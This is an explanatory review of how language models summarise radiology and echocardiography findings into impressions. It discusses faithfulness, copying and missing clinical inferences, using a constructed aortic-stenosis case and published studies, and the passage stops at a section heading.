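# Faithfulness failures in clinical report summarisation: copied sentences and missing clinical inferences

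## Findings, impressions and the models that write one from the other

A radiology report is a radiologist's record of what an X-ray, CT or MRI examination showed. Echocardiography, the ultrasound examination of the heart, produces a similar report. Both have a long findings section, which lists observations and measurements, and a much shorter impression, which explains what they mean. Impressions take time and concentration to write, and since 2018 researchers have trained language models to draft them from the findings. The drafts are usually fluent, but some repeat important sentences from the findings without giving the diagnosis, severity grade or advice that a specialist would have drawn from those sentences.

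### How the reports are built

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2018) describe the usual radiology workflow in *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings*. A background section comes first, with the reason for the examination, the patient's history and any earlier images for comparison. The radiologist dictates the findings and then condenses the important ones into the impression, with the patient's condition in mind. The impression can be much shorter than the findings. In one example, the findings for an ankle X-ray cover mineralization, alignment, fractures, joint spaces, effusion and soft tissues, and the whole impression is "normal left ankle radiographs".

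For an echocardiography report, a sonographer typically acquires the images and takes the measurements, and a physician, usually a cardiologist, interprets them and signs the final version. *Guidelines for the Standardization of Adult Echocardiography Reporting* (Taub, Stainback and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current recommendations of the American Society of Echocardiography (ASE). The body of the report goes through the heart structure by structure (chambers, valves, great vessels, pericardium), and the reader describes the form and then the function of each. The impression, which the guideline calls the "summary statement", goes at the top of the report, straight after the patient's details and the reason for the study. It serves the same purpose as a radiologist's impression, which normally comes last.

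The main reader is the referring physician, who ordered the examination and has to decide what to do next. Zhang and colleagues cite two surveys, from 1988 and 2011, for the claim that over half of referring physicians read only the impression. Those physicians will not see anything the impression leaves out. The figure is best treated as rough, because Zhang and colleagues give it in a single sentence, with no breakdown by specialty or type of examination, and the older survey predates electronic records. There is good reason to expect the same habit in cardiology. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement for the British Society of Echocardiography, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) note that echocardiography reports are highly technical and hard for non-specialists to follow, which gives a general practitioner a strong reason to go straight to the summary.

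Newer work has studied what readers prefer rather than what they skip. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, showed ten clinicians three impressions for each of a set of CT reports on cancer patients, without revealing who or what had written them. The radiologists strongly preferred short impressions. The oncologists, for whom such reports are written, had no significant preference, and found the longest version slightly clearer but no more useful. Other radiologists also read old impressions when they compare a new scan with an earlier one, and patients increasingly read them too, so an impression has several kinds of reader with different needs.

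### What goes into an impression

The writer of an impression may select findings, restate them, infer something from them and recommend action. These tasks are easy to confuse because a good impression may do all four in two lines. Examples from the radiographs that Zhang and colleagues collected help to distinguish them.

Selection is the most visible step in writing an impression from findings. The findings for one abdominal X-ray mention wires from old chest surgery, surgical clips, an implanted defibrillator, small pleural effusions and a dilated small bowel with several air-fluid levels. The radiologist's impression covers only the bowel. Restatement changes the words but keeps the information. For example, a heart described as "mildly enlarged" in the findings of a chest X-ray becomes "cardiomegaly", the medical term for an enlarged heart, in the impression.

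Inference adds information that is not in the findings. In one shoulder X-ray report, the findings record a calcification of the rotator cuff, and the radiologist wrote in the impression that it may be due to calcific tendinitis. The radiologist drew that diagnosis from knowing what calcium there usually means. Recommendation goes further and proposes what to do about the probable condition, such as repeating the scan in three months. Zhang and colleagues found that their model tended to miss follow-up procedures that radiologists had recommended, and they thought this was because the findings often do not contain them.

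The boundary between selection and inference is less clear than this suggests, because a radiologist may state the diagnosis in the findings. In the abdominal X-ray report, the findings already described the bowel pattern as consistent with small bowel obstruction. A model could copy that phrase into the impression and give the diagnosis without inferring anything. If the radiologist had kept the phrase for the impression, the model would have had to infer the diagnosis. Any count of missing inferences therefore depends partly on where specialists put their conclusions.

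Taub and colleagues are fairly definite about what belongs in an echocardiography summary. For a full examination through the chest wall they list five elements:

- the function of the left and right ventricles
- the presence or absence of significant valve abnormalities
- clinically important positive findings
- relevant negative findings, where there are any
- a comparison with earlier studies

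They also say that the summary should not "simply reproduce whole sections of the body of the report", and their table of dos and don'ts discourages long summaries that repeat findings without clinical relevance or synthesis. Abnormal numbers need an interpretation beside them. For example, a left atrial volume index of 35 mL/m² should come with the statement that the left atrium is mildly dilated. If a valve is abnormal, the reader should report whether it is narrowed (stenosis) or leaking (regurgitation) and grade the problem as mild, moderate or severe.

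Taub and colleagues do not require the imaging reader to suggest further imaging or a consultation, only to consider doing so in light of the clinical context. They do want the summary to relate the findings to the reason for the study and to give the referring clinician enough information to consider the next step. They apply this to all non-invasive imaging reports, including cardiac MRI. Under the ASE's standard, then, an impression must interpret the findings but need not always give advice.

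The severity grade also affects how quickly a finding must be reported. Taub and colleagues list severe valve stenosis, especially when it is new, among the critical findings that call for telling the ordering clinician directly within minutes. ASE's one-page guide on the aortic valve, *Standardized Echocardiography Reporting Improves Detection and Management of Aortic Stenosis* (2026), repeats the point and offers sample report wording, saying that the stenosis "may warrant treatment" and that "further evaluation and/or referral should be considered". Edwards Lifesciences, which makes replacement valves, supported the guide with an educational grant, so its support for referral deserves some skepticism, though the sample wording is cautious.

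### Training a model on pairs

Hospital archives hold thousands of reports in which a specialist has written both the findings and the impression. Each report provides a training pair, with the findings as the input and the specialist's impression, called the reference impression, as the target. Zhang and colleagues built an early dataset of this kind from X-ray reports written at Stanford Hospital between 2000 and 2014. They split the 87,127 reports left after filtering into 60,990 for training, 8,712 for tuning and 17,425 for testing.

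Training works one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a fragment of a word). The model receives the findings and the first few words of the reference impression, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model so that the word the specialist actually wrote becomes more probable. In symbols, for findings x and a reference impression y with words y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the sum

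−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

over all the pairs. After enough of them the model can start from new findings and write an impression in the specialists' manner. Nothing in the formula marks one word as part of a diagnosis and another as part of a copied phrase. They count alike.

The 2018 network learned the task almost from scratch. Later systems start with a large language model that has already learned general language, and often a good deal of medicine, from a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the pairs. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and needs more computer memory than most hospitals have to spare.

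Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the original weights. For a large weight matrix W, training produces two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W (usually with a scaling constant on BA). A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. If B and A share a dimension, the "rank", of 16, they have about 131,000 entries between them, less than one per cent as many. The quantized version, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at lower precision, typically 4 bits per number instead of the usual 16. A model with seven billion weights then takes up about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14, and a hospital can fine-tune it on a single good graphics card without sending patient records anywhere.

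Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user gives a general-purpose model the findings, written instructions and sometimes a few finished examples, and relies on what the model has already learned. Phadke and colleagues compared the two approaches on 200 CT reports from one cancer centre. They used three sets of impressions, written by a commercial model fine-tuned on the institution's own reports, a general model whose prompt contained more than a dozen best practices for impression writing, and the original radiologists.

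| Source of the impression | Mean length (words) | Mean number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologist | 41.2 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned model | 34.2 | 3.0 |
| Prompted general model | 75.1 | 6.3 |

The fine-tuned model had picked up the radiologists' brevity, while the general model listed about twice as many things despite its instructions. Radiologists rated the general model's impressions slightly more complete and far less concise. Some of the researchers work at Rad AI, a company that sells impression-drafting software, so the preference results call for some care. Word counts are harder to bias, and they show that fine-tuning is good at teaching house style, including how long an impression should be and what local radiologists usually leave out. They don't show whether it also teaches a model to draw the same conclusions as those radiologists.

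Phadke and colleagues describe commercial impression-drafting systems as already widespread in radiology. By contrast, Bennett and colleagues rate language-model reporting tools for echocardiography at level 1 to 2 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning they are still in early research.

### One echocardiogram, four impressions

The following case is constructed. It describes no real patient, and the four impressions below are not the output of any model. The findings section of an echocardiogram reads:

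*The aortic valve is calcified with restricted opening. Aortic valve area 0.8 cm². Mean gradient 26 mmHg. Left ventricular ejection fraction 30%. Stroke volume index is low.*

Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the aortic valve, through which the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pumps blood to the rest of the body. The mean gradient is the average pressure difference across the valve while blood flows through it. The ejection fraction is the share of the ventricle's blood that leaves with each beat, and 30% is well below normal. The stroke volume index is the volume of blood pumped per beat divided by the patient's body surface area.

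The mean gradient alone suggests moderate aortic stenosis, since the conventional scale classes 20 to 39 mmHg as moderate and 40 mmHg or more as severe. The valve area, however, suggests severe disease, because it falls in the range of 1.0 cm² or less. *Categories of Aortic Stenosis* (Ho, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that echocardiographic measurements disagree in up to 40% of cases, mainly because of measurement error and low flow.

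Low flow matters because the gradient varies with the square of the flow. Halving the flow through the same opening cuts the gradient to a quarter, so a weak ventricle can produce a modest gradient across a badly narrowed valve. In the constructed case, if the flow rate rose by a quarter and the opening stayed the same, the gradient would rise to 26 × 1.25², or about 41 mmHg, and the patient would meet the threshold for severe stenosis on that measure too.

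The current European guideline (European Society of Cardiology and European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery, 2025) has a category for such patients, low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis with reduced ejection fraction. Ho and colleagues summarise its criteria as a valve area of 1.0 cm² or less, a mean gradient below 40 mmHg, an ejection fraction below 50% and a stroke volume index of 35 mL/m² or less. The constructed patient meets all four.

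That still does not establish that the stenosis is severe. The review *Understanding the Transvalvular Gradient in Aortic Stenosis* explains that low flow also reduces the opening of the valve and makes the calculated area too small. A valve with only mild or moderate narrowing may therefore look severely narrowed because the ventricle is too weak to push it open. Cardiologists call this pseudo-severe stenosis, and Ho and colleagues report that it makes up 5 to 35% of low-flow, low-gradient cases, depending on the diagnostic criteria. The usual way to tell the two apart is a dobutamine stress echocardiogram, in which a drug makes the heart pump harder. In truly severe stenosis the gradient rises and the area hardly changes, while in pseudo-severe stenosis the area increases to more than 1.0 cm² and the gradient stays below 40 mmHg. Some hearts do not respond enough for the test to be conclusive.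 In an early study of 24 patients, 33% showed no useful increase in pumping. A CT scan that measures the calcium in the valve can help in these cases because it does not depend on flow.

Here are four impressions that a model might write from the same findings:

- A: "Calcified aortic valve with restricted opening. Mean gradient 26 mmHg. Left ventricular ejection fraction 30%."
- B: "Reduced left ventricular systolic function, ejection fraction 30%."
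- C: "Calcified aortic valve, area 0.8 cm², with reduced ejection fraction and low stroke volume index. Possible severe low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis. Suggest dobutamine stress echocardiography or CT calcium scoring to clarify severity."
- D: "Confirmed severe aortic stenosis. Aortic valve replacement planned."

Impression A is the most interesting case because everything in it is correct and comes straight from the findings, yet it gives no diagnosis or grade. It includes the one valve measurement that looks reassuring and omits the valve area and the stroke volume index, so a physician who read nothing else would lack the numbers needed to suspect severe disease. B fails more obviously because it doesn't mention the valve. C does all four jobs, and its use of "possible" matters because many of these valves turn out to be pseudo-severe. D sounds the most decisive but has the least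 support, since no test has confirmed the severity and the findings contain no plan for an operation.

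## What it means for a summary to be faithful

Impression A is accurate but gives no diagnosis. Whether it is a faithful summary depends on the definition of faithfulness, and the people who build and grade summarisers do not agree on one.

A summary is faithful when the source text supports what it states. It is factually correct when what it states is true of the patient, whether or not the source mentions it. It is complete when it includes everything the reader needs, both what the source states and what follows from it. It is clinically useful when it helps the reader answer the question behind the examination and decide what to do next. The four impressions of the constructed echocardiogram score differently on each of these criteria.

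| Impression | Faithful | Factually correct | Complete | Clinically useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied observations, no valve area | Yes, statement by statement | Yes, if the measurements are right | No | Barely, since the gradient alone reassures |
| B: weak ventricle only | Yes | Yes, if the measurement is right | No | To a reader who asked only about the ventricle |
| C: possible diagnosis and a suggested test | Disputed | Yes, as a statement of possibility | Yes | Yes |
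| D: confirmed diagnosis, surgery planned | No | Nobody can tell from the findings | No | Harmful unless it happens to be true |

D could be true without being faithful. Suppose the patient had a stress echocardiogram at another hospital last week, and a surgeon has already booked the operation. D would then be entirely correct, but the findings still wouldn't support it, and a model that had seen only the findings would have been right by luck.

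A summary can also be faithful but wrong if the findings contain an error. Cardiologists usually calculate both the valve area and the stroke volume from the square of the diameter of the channel just below the valve. If the sonographer measured a 2.0 cm channel as 1.7 cm, both results would be 28% too low. The findings would then list a valve area of 1.1 cm², which is outside the severe range, as 0.8 cm², and C would faithfully repeat the error.

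A summary's completeness also doesn't determine its usefulness. B omits the valve, but it would still answer the question of an oncologist who ordered the scan only to see whether chemotherapy had weakened the heart. C with twenty normal observations added would omit nothing, but the impression would be harder to use.

### Contradictions and additions

D fails because it adds things. A summary can also fail by misreporting what the source contains, for instance by giving an ejection fraction of 26% because the model confused it with the gradient. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that a reader could not infer from it.

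Intrinsic errors do not always contradict the source. In one example, a news article mentioned Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a model called him the "former London mayor", which the article neither stated nor denied. A grading scheme in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) makes a distinction that suits radiology better. It counts a claim as contradicted if the report states the opposite or gives an incompatible side of the body or severity, and as not addressed if the report does not mention the finding. The difference matters because a clinician can catch a contradiction by rereading the report, but has to look elsewhere to check an addition.

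Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare each of 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries, four by different models and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the models' summaries contained a hallucination, mostly extrinsic. So did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, because the journalists knew things that the body of the article left out. Similarly, a radiologist who writes an impression with the patient's previous scan in mind may include information that the findings section leaves out.

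Some unsupported additions are true. Maynez and colleagues judged over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations to be wrong, but Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much lower share with a newer model on the same kind of article. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries. Excluding 55 that misrepresented the source, 862 had no basis in the article, and 441 of those, just over half, were true. For example, one article referred only to "Mr Juncker", and the model correctly added his first name and his office, President of the European Commission.

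The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail was enough to fail it, while Cao and colleagues judged each item separately. Both studied models that are now several generations old, so the rates are best read as historical.

Medicine also differs from news because readers can check some facts, such as whether an operation is planned, only in the patient's own record. General medical knowledge is easier to check. A reader can confirm in a guideline that a valve area of 0.8 cm² falls in the severe range, just as anyone can look up who ran the European Commission.

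### The argument that copying is always faithful

There is a simple argument that a model which only copies cannot be unfaithful:

- A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it.
- The source supports any sentence copied from it.
- Therefore a summary made of copied sentences is faithful.

Summary A is almost entirely copied, so it ought to pass as faithful. The claim that copied sentences are faithful is the easier one to test, and it fails if the model copies only part of a sentence. If the findings read "Severe stenosis cannot be excluded" and the model copied only "Severe stenosis", the impression would assert a diagnosis that the cardiologist had declined to make. Copying whole sentences avoids this error, but the qualifier may just as well be in the next sentence.

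Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often news summaries made of copied text are unfaithful. They asked people to check 1,600 summaries for problems. Sixteen systems had assembled these from sentences or clauses of 100 articles. One article described an army expedition to remove rubbish from Everest. A system put the fragments "More than 200 climbers have died" and "to clean up the trash" side by side, falsely implying that the climbers died in the clean-up.

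The annotators found a problem in 30.3% of the summaries, but they defined unfaithfulness broadly. The most common problems were pronouns (15.4%) and connecting words (10.7%) that referred to something missing from the summary, which confuses readers more than it misinforms them. Pronouns and connecting words much less often made a summary convey something the article did not support (3.9% and 1.1%). Echocardiography findings consist mostly of short statements with few pronouns, so these problems are probably less common in them. A belongs to a further group, 4.9% of the summaries, that misled people without any of these errors, for example by selecting one-sided facts.

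Clinical records can also mislead because they go out of date. For *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023), six clinicians checked 29 model-written summaries of hospital stays against the patients' notes. One summary contained the line "Rest - as per assessment", copied word for word from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. The line was faithful to that note but not to the record as a whole. This problem is less likely in a summary of a single echocardiogram report, unless the report quotes earlier studies.

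A avoids these errors because its sentences are intact and current, but it omits the findings that accompanied them in the report. Low flow reduces the gradient, so "Stroke volume index is low" qualifies the gradient even though no "however" or "because" joins the two sentences. Without that sentence and the valve area, the gradient is still correct but suggests moderate stenosis.

The weak point is therefore the claim that a summary is faithful if the findings support each of its statements. Readers of an impression assume that its writer picked the measurements that matter. Under the American Society of Echocardiography's guideline, the summary should mention any significant valve abnormality, so a colleague who sees only a gradient of 26 mmHg may reasonably conclude that the valve is no worse than moderate. The findings do not support that conclusion, but A never states it. Someone who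 wants a checker to be able to verify faithfulness line by line can keep the argument and accept that A is faithful, adding that faithfulness guarantees less than its name suggests.

### The argument that a correct inference is unfaithful

A second argument works against C:

- The findings do not state the diagnosis.
- The source does not support what it does not state.
- Therefore an impression that gives the diagnosis is unfaithful, even if the diagnosis is right.

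The premise about the findings holds for C. The word "stenosis" does not appear in the findings, so on the strictest reading any impression that named the disease would be unfaithful.

Some graders apply that reading. *AgenticSum* (2026) instructs a judge model not to use clinical knowledge, reasoning or common sense, and to treat the document as the only ground truth. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) grades radiology summaries on several criteria, and its faithfulness criterion counts any diagnosis or inference not stated in the findings as a failure, "however plausible". Both standards would pass A and fail C.

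A strict standard of faithfulness has some merit. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) includes a summary of a consultation in which a doctor diagnosed acanthosis nigricans, a darkening and thickening of the skin. The model that wrote the summary added insulin resistance and metabolic syndrome, and offered polycystic ovary syndrome as an explanation. All three are known to accompany the skin condition, but nobody in the consultation had mentioned them, and an association in patients generally does not show that this patient has any of them. A clinician might have ordered hormone tests because of the summary.

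The trouble is the step from "not stated" to "not supported". Maynez and colleagues explicitly excluded from their hallucinations anything that a reader could infer from the document. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, turned the distinction into definitions. Write F for the source text, K for knowledge of the world and s for a statement in the summary, and read F ⊨ s as "s follows logically from F". Then:

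- if F ⊨ s, the source supports s, either explicitly or by implication
- if F alone does not entail s but F and K together do, s is "out-dependent"
- if even F and K together do not entail s, and F does not contradict it, s is fabricated

Their standard example is an article that mentions a golfer's green jacket and a summary that says he won the Masters. A reader needs some knowledge of golf to see that the two mean the same thing. Among 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries of general texts, about 9% depended on outside knowledge in this way ("out-dependent"), while 15% were fabricated or contradicted the source. Ding and colleagues classed out-dependent sentences as neither faithful nor unfaithful.

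In the echocardiogram example, K includes the European guideline's criteria for low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis, and F includes four observations that meet them. Together they entail that the patient belongs in that category, but not that the stenosis is severe, because K also includes the fact that some of these valves are pseudo-severe. C is faithful because it includes the word "possible". Without that word, the diagnosis would not follow from F and K, although it might well be correct. D is unfaithful because "confirmed" does not follow, however much cardiology the reader knows, and its surgical plan cannot be inferred from general medical knowledge.

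So support can reasonably draw on medical knowledge, but how much is harder to settle. The rubric in *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) is lenient, letting a judge accept any statement that is reasonable given the context and standard domain knowledge. It was designed for checking the discussion sections of teaching cases, where the judge also sees the images. If a grader used it on impressions, an unhedged "severe aortic stenosis" would probably pass, because a valve area of 0.8 cm² makes that diagnosis reasonable. That standard is too loose for a condition that so many others resemble.

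A middle course is to let graders use published criteria and settled definitions, but require that the conclusion follow from them rather than merely sound likely. Ding and colleagues required annotators to cite a reliable outside page whenever they called a sentence out-dependent, and a grader who accepts C could be required to do the same. Some cases would still be hard to judge, because guidelines change and specialists disagree about borderline valves.

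Ordinary instructions for writing impressions make sense only if a faithful summary may include inferences from the report. The prompt in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) requires an impression that answers the clinical question and gives the referring doctor a clear basis for decisions, using only the information in the report. For the constructed patient, the decision depends on a category that the report never names, so a model could satisfy the whole prompt only if "using the information" includes reasoning from it.

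### Stated certainty and added advice

One word can decide whether a summary is faithful, so it matters whether models keep such words. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* by altering the impressions of CT and MRI reports. They either swapped terms from a radiologist-checked dictionary of 247 (such as "mild" for "severe", or "no evidence" for "cannot exclude") or deleted whole points. Six language models then wrote plain-language summaries for patients from the original and altered versions of 300 reports. Each model used a detailed prompt and a concise one, which produced 18,000 pairs to grade in total.

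GPT-5 did the grading. It extracted the condition, location, severity and certainty of each finding, and then scored whether a summary kept the unaltered facts (factual faithfulness) and whether it kept the stated level of certainty (certainty fidelity). It also scored whether the summary reflected the edits and whether it introduced anything new. The best summariser was GPT-5-mini, with these scores out of 1:

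| Edit to the impression | Prompt | Factual faithfulness | Certainty fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms swapped | Detailed | 0.851 | 0.849 |
| Terms swapped | Concise | 0.859 | 0.848 |
| Points removed | Detailed | 0.942 | 0.893 |
| Points removed | Concise | 0.950 | 0.897 |

The scores for factual faithfulness and certainty are almost the same when terms are swapped, partly because a summary had to keep each finding's certainty to count as factually faithful. The rows for removed points are more informative. Each covers 600 summaries, and if 94.2% passed on facts and 89.3% passed on certainty, at least 29 must have passed on facts but failed on certainty. The study's rubric rules out that combination, so GPT-5 either scored the two separately or applied the rubric unevenly.

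Paschali and colleagues describe a summary that conveyed the report's uncertainty correctly but got a fact wrong. It summarised a report on blood clots in the lungs and kept the hedging about raised pressure in the heart, but put the clots in "the smaller airways" when they were in the blood vessels.

The swapped terms give the clearest sign that summaries easily lose a report's degree of certainty. GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect 22.3% of the changes to words expressing confidence, compared with 8.1% of the changes to disease names. Changes involving "suspicious", which the study classes as a descriptor, were missing in 24 of 46 cases.

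This is decent evidence that a summary can be faithful on either facts or certainty without being faithful on both, and weaker evidence of how often that happens. Two radiologists regraded 105 cases and agreed with each other only modestly, with a macro-F1 (an agreement score that is 1 when two graders match perfectly) of 0.54 on factual faithfulness and 0.50 on certainty. GPT-5 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The summarisers date from 2024 and 2025, and they rewrote finished impressions for patients, which is easier than writing an impression from findings.

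In the same study, Paschali and colleagues sorted 100 hallucinations by hand and found that 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the impression did not contain, while only two were invented diseases. By the study's criterion, the suggestion of a further test in C's last sentence would also be a hallucination. This criterion is sensible for a leaflet that explains a specialist's conclusions to a patient. It fits less well when the model is drafting those conclusions, because the specialist might include advice in them. Advice is also neither true nor false of the patient, so a grader can only judge whether the findings and accepted practice justify it.

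### Is a missing inference a faithfulness failure?

A gives no diagnosis, and there are three plausible views of what kind of fault that is.

The simplest view is that a missing clinical inference is a failure of completeness, not of faithfulness. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024) treats accurate representation of the record and coverage of its full context as separate requirements, both necessary for safe use. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) likewise sets separate limits on the risk of including unsupported sentences in a medical summary and the risk of omitting important source sentences.

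The best reason to separate faithfulness from completeness is that they need different checks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and had judge models score both. A judge that assessed only faithfulness scored 0.875 at telling the flawed note from the clean one when the error was an addition or alteration, but 0.500, no better than chance, when something was missing. Calling omissions unfaithful would not help such a judge find them.

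The main objection is that completeness, as researchers usually measure it, also misses inferences. Bedi and colleagues count an omission when an important source sentence has no counterpart in the summary. Fox and colleagues remove facts that the consultation had established. An impression that copied all of the echocardiogram's findings would omit no source sentence and invent nothing, so it would pass on both counts but still lack a diagnosis. The completeness view works only if completeness covers what follows from the source as well as what the source states.

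Another view is that a missing inference becomes a faithfulness failure when the summary misleads about the report as a whole. Adams and colleagues had clinicians use the category "Missing Details" for summary items that lead to a misleading conclusion because they lack important information. It covered 3% of the items they checked, and the clinicians judged 37% of those errors critical, meaning they could harm the patient's present or future treatment. The category fits A well, since its gradient is such an item. The view also matches common sense, because few people would call a witness faithful who told only the reassuring half of the truth.

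This view makes it hard to decide which omissions count as failures, because every summary leaves things out and whether an omission misleads depends on what the reader assumes. B never mentions the valve, and a physician who expects the summary to report valve problems might conclude that there are none. Adams and colleagues found that clinicians' reasons for calling an error minor or critical were highly specific to the patient, which makes a general rule hard to write. An impression that copied all the findings but left out the diagnosis would mislead very few cardiologists, so this view would not count the missing diagnosis as a faithfulness failure.

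On the last view, the answer depends on the reader's question. An impression is written to answer a referring physician, and both the American Society of Echocardiography's guideline and the prompt in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* tie it to the reason for the examination. B would serve an oncologist watching for damage from chemotherapy, but not a general practitioner who heard a heart murmur.

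Answering the reader's question makes a summary useful, but it is a poor test of faithfulness because the same words about the same findings would be faithful for one reader and unfaithful for another. Requests for scans are also often vague, and other doctors will later read the impression with their own questions. Some findings matter whatever anyone asked. An oncologist would certainly want to know that the patient may have a severely narrowed valve.

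From here on, this report uses "faithful" in the narrow sense, meaning that the source text supports each statement in the summary with the certainty that the statement expresses. A statement may rely on accepted medical knowledge, provided that the conclusion follows and does not depend on facts found only elsewhere in the patient's record. By this definition, A, B and C are faithful and D is not. Omitting the diagnosis makes A misleading but not unfaithful. Zhang, Wan and Bansal, like Adams and colleagues, use the word more broadly, so their error rates include some summaries that are faithful in the narrow sense.

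## Copying sentences from the findings

Specialists also copy from the findings, so the copying in impression A is not necessarily a fault. To judge whether a model copies too much, researchers need to measure its copying and estimate how much specialists copy.

### Exact, near and stitched copying

Exact copying reproduces a phrase or sentence unchanged, as A does with "Mean gradient 26 mmHg". Near-copying changes a few words but keeps the information, as when A shortens "The aortic valve is calcified with restricted opening" to "Calcified aortic valve with restricted opening". Stitched copying joins fragments from different places into a new sentence.

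Stitching is the riskiest because it combines copied fragments in a new way. For one shoulder X-ray in the Stanford data, the findings recorded a "highly comminuted fracture of the humeral head" (the top of the upper arm bone was broken into several pieces) and a likely fracture of the scapular body, in the shoulder blade. Using only words from the findings, the model built by Zhang and colleagues wrote "highly comminuted fracture of the scapular body and likely fracture of the scapular body". They present this as an example of redundancy, but it also puts the worse fracture in the wrong bone.

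### Measuring how much a summary copies

The simplest measure is the share of neighbouring word pairs in the summary that never occur side by side in the source. Researchers often call this novelty. Impression A has 15 words and 12 pairs, not counting pairs that run from one sentence into the next. Only "calcified aortic" and "valve with" are new, so A's novelty is 2/12, or 17%.

*Newsroom* (2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, introduced two measures of the length of copied fragments. If F is the set of fragments that a summary S shares with its source, and |f| is the number of words in a fragment, then

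coverage = Σ|f| / |S|

density = Σ|f|² / |S|

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that are in copied fragments. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, counting uncopied words as zero, so it rises when a writer copies long passages. A ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. Impression A breaks into fragments of one, two, three, four and five words, so its coverage is 1.0 and its density is 55/15, or about 3.7.

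The compression ratio is the length of the summary divided by the length of the source. For A it is 15/27, or 0.56. Some researchers instead report the share of words removed, so 75% can mean that the summary is three quarters as long as the source or only one quarter as long.

The same calculations for all four impressions of the constructed echocardiogram give these results:

| Impression | Word pairs not in the findings | Coverage | Density |
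|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied observations, no valve area | 2 of 12 (17%) | 1.00 | 3.7 |
| B: weak ventricle only | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| C: possible diagnosis and a suggested test | 22 of 29 (76%) | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| D: confirmed diagnosis, surgery planned | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0.38 | 0.6 |

Impression D has the least copying and is the only unfaithful one of the four. These measures compare only wording, so they score a correct inference much the same as an invention. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) propose new scores for how far a summary departs from its source, and use one of them to pick out news summaries that a person should check for hallucination. In clinical text, summaries with very low novelty scores may also need checking, for missing conclusions.

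### The pointer-generator network

Early neural summarisers could write only words from a fixed vocabulary, and they often got details wrong. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives an example in which a news article reported the Nigerian president's confidence that his government could "thwart criminals". A standard network wrote that the government was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". To fix this, See and colleagues used a pointer-generator network, which can either write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. Zhang and colleagues adapted it for radiology a year later.

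To write each word of an impression, the network goes through these steps:

1. An encoder has already read the findings and turned each word i into a list of numbers, hᵢ. A decoder keeps a similar list, sₜ, that represents the impression so far.
2. The network scores each word of the findings against the decoder's state: eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W_h hᵢ + W_s sₜ + b). The letters v, W_h, W_s and b stand for numbers learned in training.
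3. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights aᵢ that add up to 1. These weights are the attention distribution, which shows where in the findings the network is looking.
4. The network averages the hᵢ using these weights to get a context vector, h* = Σ aᵢhᵢ. From h* and sₜ it computes P_vocab, a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
5. It then computes the generation probability, p_gen = σ(w_h·h* + w_s·sₜ + w_x·xₜ + b_ptr), where xₜ represents the previous word and the function σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1.
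6. Finally, it mixes the two sources of words:

P(w) = p_gen P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) Σ aᵢ

The last sum runs over every position i in the findings where the word w occurs.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network has just written "Mean gradient" for the constructed patient. The generation probability is 0.2, the attention weight on "26" is 0.9, and the vocabulary distribution gives "26" a probability of 0.01. The probability of writing "26" is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.72. The word "stenosis" does not occur in the findings, so its copying term is zero, and its probability could not exceed 0.2 even if the vocabulary distribution gave it a probability of 1. In general, a low generation probability limits how likely the network is to write a diagnosis that the findings do not name.

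In See and colleagues' experiments, p_gen averaged about 0.53 by the end of training but only 0.17 when the trained network summarised new articles. They think this is because the network could see the correct previous words during training but not afterwards. Its summaries copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written summaries. The remaining 65% included shortened sentences and stitched fragments.

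Copying made the details more reliable, and See and colleagues report that the pointer-generator's summaries contained no fabrications. In their own example, however, the model wrote that the president planned to "fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria", whereas the article described corruption as a national problem and put the violence in the northeast. This is the same kind of stitching error as the misplaced shoulder fracture.

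### Copying without a special component

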